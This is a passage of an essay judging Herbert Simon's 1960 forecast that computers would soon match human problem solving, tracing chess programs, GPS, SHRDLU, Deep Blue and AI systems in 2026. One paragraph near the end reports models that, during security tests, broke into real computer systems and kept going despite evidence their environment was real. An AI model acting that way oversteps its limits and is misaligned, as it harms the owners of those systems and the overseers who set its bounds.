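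The computer scientist Peter Kassan made the fullest argument of this kind in *Skeptic* magazine in 2006. He reviewed fifty years of broken promises, including Douglas Lenat's forecast that his CYC project, a huge store of hand-entered facts, would have human breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. Kassan concluded that human-level AI was receding into the future "like the mirage it is". The roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast in 1997 that computer hardware would match the brain in the 2020s. Kassan dismissed this as science fiction, although the 2020s were still fourteen years away.

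Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* reports that people weary of AI publicity now cite Dreyfus as a philosopher who foresaw the present difficulties in 1965 and suffered professionally for it. The essay compares the tone of this revival to that of a conspiracy theory and counters it with Papert's reply to Dreyfus.

The inference from Simon's failure to the failure of today's forecasters has several weaknesses, including selection bias. Simon's forecasts are famous because they were bold and wrong, and famous misses cannot show how often forecasters in general are wrong.

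A more basic weakness is that one would expect a run of failures before a success. Suppose that some machine ability arrives in 2030, and that every year from 1960 onwards somebody predicts it within ten years. At the end of 2020, 51 of these forecasts have reached their deadlines and all have failed, yet the forecast made in 2020 is correct. The record gives a reader good reason to doubt anyone as confident as Simon was about a ten-year limit, since so many able people have misjudged how much work remained. But a reader cannot tell from it which year's forecast will be the first to come true without also asking whether the evidence behind a new forecast is better than a few programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems in elementary logic.

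The other difficulty is that the sceptics made forecasts too. Bar-Hillel said that no imaginable program could understand the sentence about the box and the pen. Kassan used a similar example, in which a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, or because "they" feared it. He thought working out who "they" were might take unlimited knowledge of the world. Chatbots now routinely handle both examples.

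## Whether the prediction came true, by 1970 and since

By 1970, the end of the decade Simon had allowed, computers could match people on some puzzles and in elementary logic, but on little else. If "duplicating" the brain's problem solving means getting results as good as a person's, the prediction had failed.

### What programs could do in 1970

The gap is easiest to measure in chess, because chess players have ratings. From 31 August to 2 September 1970, six programs competed at the New York Hilton in the first chess tournament between computers. Newborn (2020), one of the organisers, recalls in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess* that experts in the audience laughed when one program made the worst possible eighth and ninth moves. That program lost to one by Hans Berliner, a doctoral student at Simon's university. Students at Northwestern University won the tournament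 with CHESS 3.0.

In an article for ChessBase, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer rates the programs of 1970 at roughly 1,400. MacHack, the MIT program that had beaten Dreyfus, did not take part. Its author, Richard Greenblatt, remembered its official rating as 1,523, while the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1,400 and Newborn about 1,600. A good high-school player might have any of these ratings. The world champion, Boris Spassky, was rated nearly 2,700. Under the usual rating formula, a player 1,200 points weaker can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(1200/400)) points per game, or about one point in every thousand games.

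The General Problem Solver (GPS) was the best-known attempt at a program that could do more than one thing. Ernst and Newell's *GPS* (1969), which grew out of a 1966 thesis, covers eleven kinds of task, including Missionaries and Cannibals, integration in calculus, and working out the grammar of simple sentences. That was an unusual range for a single program. But Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) point out in *In Pursuit of Mind* that a programmer had to formulate each problem first. For a journey, the programmer has to decide to include location, tickets and money and leave out the colour of the taxi.

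This preparation can be most of the work of solving a problem. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's article on the state of their theory in 1970, gives the example of a tennis club that has 109 entrants for a knockout tournament and wants the draw that needs the fewest matches. There are too many possible draws to search through, but no search is needed, because each match eliminates one player and 108 players must go, so every draw takes 108 matches. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people find such a description. A student at Carnegie had made a start with a program that read simplified rules for a card or board game and then played it legally, though not well.

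The most impressive program of the time was probably SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed ordinary English sentences about toy blocks on a table, and the program moved the blocks with a simulated arm, answered questions about them and explained why it had moved them. SHRDLU could often work out what the word "it" referred to, though Dreyfus had thought this kind of ambiguity would defeat computers. But it could do this only because its world contained little besides blocks, pyramids and a box.

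Researchers at MIT knew this was a serious limit. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* contrasted "toy" problems, such as puzzles and games, with the problem of collecting and organising general knowledge. They also expected little progress in theorem proving until programs could handle simplifying assumptions properly.

In 1973 the British government's research council published a harsher assessment by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities that heuristics were meant to control. Lighthill was an outsider, and AI researchers disputed his report, particularly his low opinion of work on robots. But his main complaint, that methods that worked on small problems failed on large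 ones, fits the record of the programs described here.

### Following people's steps

Simon had more to show if "duplicating" means going through the same steps as a person. One of the puzzles that he and Newell studied most closely was this sum, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, which is possible only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and a 1 carries in. T is already 0, so E is 9. The solver continues like this, always choosing a column with few unknowns, and reaches 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

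There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits. Trying them all at five a minute, without a break, would take 50 days, yet many people solve the puzzle within ten minutes. Simon and Newell found that people filled in the letters in roughly the same order. A program that took one step at a time, had a small short-term memory and started with the most constrained columns would use that order too.

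The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the puzzle largely determines the order. Any sensible solver would find T before O, however it worked. Simon and Newell said that such experiments reveal a great deal about the task and only a little about the person. They therefore also used eye movements and recordings of people thinking aloud, and concluded that their theory explained most of the behaviour they had observed in chess, logic proofs, and puzzles like this one.

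Even in logic, the programs matched human problem solving imperfectly. People moved freely between a rough plan and the details of a proof, and according to Laird and Rosenbloom none of the early planning programs were as flexible. The work was an achievement in psychology and is the best evidence that Simon was partly right by 1970. But three highly structured tasks are a very small part of what the brain does, so the ten-year prediction failed on this reading as well.

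### How Simon marked his own forecasts

Simon's often-quoted later verdicts on his predictions are about the four that he and Newell made in 1957. He does not seem to have commented publicly on his ten-year prediction of 1960.

Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (*Fortune*, October 1964) reported that Simon still thought his 1957 forecasts were justified, with three years left for them to come true. Thirty years later, Simon told *Omni* that all of them except the one about chess had come true on time, although one could "quibble" about whether most theories in psychology had become programs. In his 1998 email to Rapaport, he called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology".

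Simon's later account of his forecast is too generous. In the 1957 talk, he had predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". By 1994 he remembered predicting that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem", which is much easier because the theorem doesn't have to be new. He didn't tell *Omni* which theorem he had in mind.

He may have meant one from the Logic Theorist. Burck reports that it found at least one proof shorter and more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. But the theorem was an old one in elementary logic, and the program was already finding proofs in 1956, before Simon made the forecast. A better candidate is a small result about lattices, a kind of algebraic structure, that a program called SAM helped prove in the mid-1960s. That result was new, but a mathematician guided the program, and few people would call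 the result important.

Simon's later account also made the music forecast easier to meet. The 1957 forecast required critics to accept the music as having "considerable aesthetic value". Simon told *Omni* that he had played recordings of two computer compositions, the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and that the musicians found them aesthetically interesting. Hiding the source was a good precaution, but Simon had chosen a few musicians himself instead of relying on critics, and "interesting" is weaker praise than the forecast required. Burck wrote that by common consent the *Illiac Suite* was "no great shakes", and he passed on the remark that repeated hearings caused exasperation. The suite was also first performed in 1956, a year before the forecast.

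Simon and Newell wrote in their article on the state of the theory in 1970 that their approach had joined the mainstream of experimental psychology. That was an impressive rise in little more than a decade, but it did not mean that the approach supplied most of the field's theories. None of the four forecasts had clearly come true by 1967.

### Deep Blue

Simon's second chess forecast was much more accurate. In June 1994 he told *Omni* that he had been wrong "by a factor of four" and that a computer would need 40 years to become champion, not 10. Forty years from his original forecast in 1957 was 1997, and in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue did not receive the title, but the 1957 forecast had allowed for rules that kept computers out.

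Gobet (2001), a psychologist who studied chess players, reports in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Simon was both pleased and disappointed by Deep Blue. He had hoped that a program would win by selective search, as people do. Deep Blue matched the champion's results but did not duplicate the champion's thinking. It could examine some 200 million positions every second, while Simon thought a person considers at most about 100 before a move.

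Faster hardware alone brought slow progress. Newborn estimates that a chess program takes about four times as long for each extra level it searches. A computer 1,000 times as fast can therefore look only about five levels further ahead, since 4⁵ is 1,024. Programmers also had to find better ways to search, and Schaeffer, writing for ChessBase, credits the yearly tournaments with spreading these ideas among teams.

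In a mid-1980s lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, Simon conceded that there were still only a few real-world applications, most of them recent. He blamed the delay on small memories, slow processors and scepticism. Scepticism, he said, had made it harder to raise money and attract students, and had drawn researchers into debates when they could have been writing programs. This is probably the closest he came to explaining why his 1960 prediction had failed, although he didn't mention the prediction.

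He added that faster machines were not critical to developing new ideas in AI, except possibly for recognising sights and sounds. That turned out to be wrong. Researchers first used large neural networks with great success on pictures and speech, then used the same approach, with far more computing power, for language, mathematics and programming.

### Problem solving in December 2026

Measured by results, computers have now gone well beyond anything Simon could show in 1970. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day. Claude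 did not work alone, since Alpöge guided the early work, but the result is still far beyond the theorems of elementary logic that the Logic Theorist proved.

AI can also handle problems that have no fixed list of moves, such as forecasting world events, where the forecaster has to decide which facts matter. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) found a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. In software, AI agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

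These systems learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, and then from practice on problems. Nobody writes down the heuristics they end up using, so the systems do not vindicate Simon's method of writing heuristics by hand.

Current models also do not work within human limits. Simon and Newell put a person's short-term memory at about seven symbols and the time needed to store a new one permanently at five or ten seconds. They also barred their programs from using abilities that people lack, such as very rapid arithmetic. A current model can work from hundreds of pages at once. So the success of 2026 does not clearly fulfill Simon's prediction if the prediction requires computers to follow the same steps as people.

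The results also have gaps. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on. Although they were very good at solving the problem as they understood it, they were bad at noticing their misunderstanding. This is a modern version of a question Simon and Newell left open in 1970, which is how a solver arrives at the right description of a problem.

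AI systems also still make mistakes on much easier questions. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, NPR (November 2026) reported that when seven chatbots were tested on practical questions about voting, 14% of the October answers were wrong or out of date. AI systems are still uneven at looking such things up and at remembering their mistakes from one month to the next, both of which an employer can usually expect of a competent person.

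### Eyes, hands and legs

Simon also predicted that machines would match the brain's problem solving well before they matched the eyes, hands and legs. This claim has proved more accurate than his date, and he continued to believe it. Staples (1983), in *Computer intelligence*, quotes him as saying it was "much easier to automate a college professor" than a bulldozer operator. Simon thought people had exaggerated the short-term prospects for robots.

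In the mid-1980s lecture, he explained this by evolution. Mammals have had some 400 million years to perfect their senses and movements, he said, while the parts of the brain that people use for abstract thought are only a couple of million years old and still rather crude. He also said that the slower progress on senses and movement had come as a surprise, although he had predicted it in 1960.

In 2026, robots' physical skills still lag behind AI's problem solving. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, and robots do a lot of work in factories and warehouses. But although AI can contribute to research mathematics, no robot can go from one unfamiliar house to the next and do a plumber's job. Evolution may be only part of the reason. Developers could train language models on a vast stock of existing writing, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel when they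 loosen a rusty pipe.

Vision fits Simon's order less well. Programs matched people on a standard test of naming the objects in photographs in about 2015, years before any program could hold a sensible conversation on most subjects. The test was much narrower than human sight, but the result makes it hard to say that vision came last.

### How late was it?

Simon allowed 10 years for chess, and it took 40. If 2026 counts as the year in which computers duplicated the brain's problem solving, his 1960 prediction took 66 years to come true instead of the 10 he expected.

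People disagree about whether the prediction has come true, partly because Simon named no test. If a computer only had to do as well as an ordinary adult on written exam questions, the date might be 2023, when GPT-4 was passing many professional exams. It hasn't happened yet if the test is taking over any office job, including the parts that nobody has written down. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation, a stricter standard than Simon's because it goes beyond problem solving.

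| Forecast | Year that counts as success | Years taken | Multiple of the ten years allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (1957) | 1997 | 40 | 4 |
| Ten-year sentence (1960) | 2023 | 63 | 6.3 |
| Ten-year sentence (1960) | 2026 | 66 | 6.6 |
| Ten-year sentence (1960) | 2030 | 70 | 7 |
| Ten-year sentence (1960) | 2040 | 80 | 8 |

The choice of year matters a good deal for judging what AI can do now, but little for judging Simon's prediction. On any of these dates, he was wrong by a factor of six to eight, a larger error than the one he admitted to in chess. If the machine must also think the way a person does, no date can be given.
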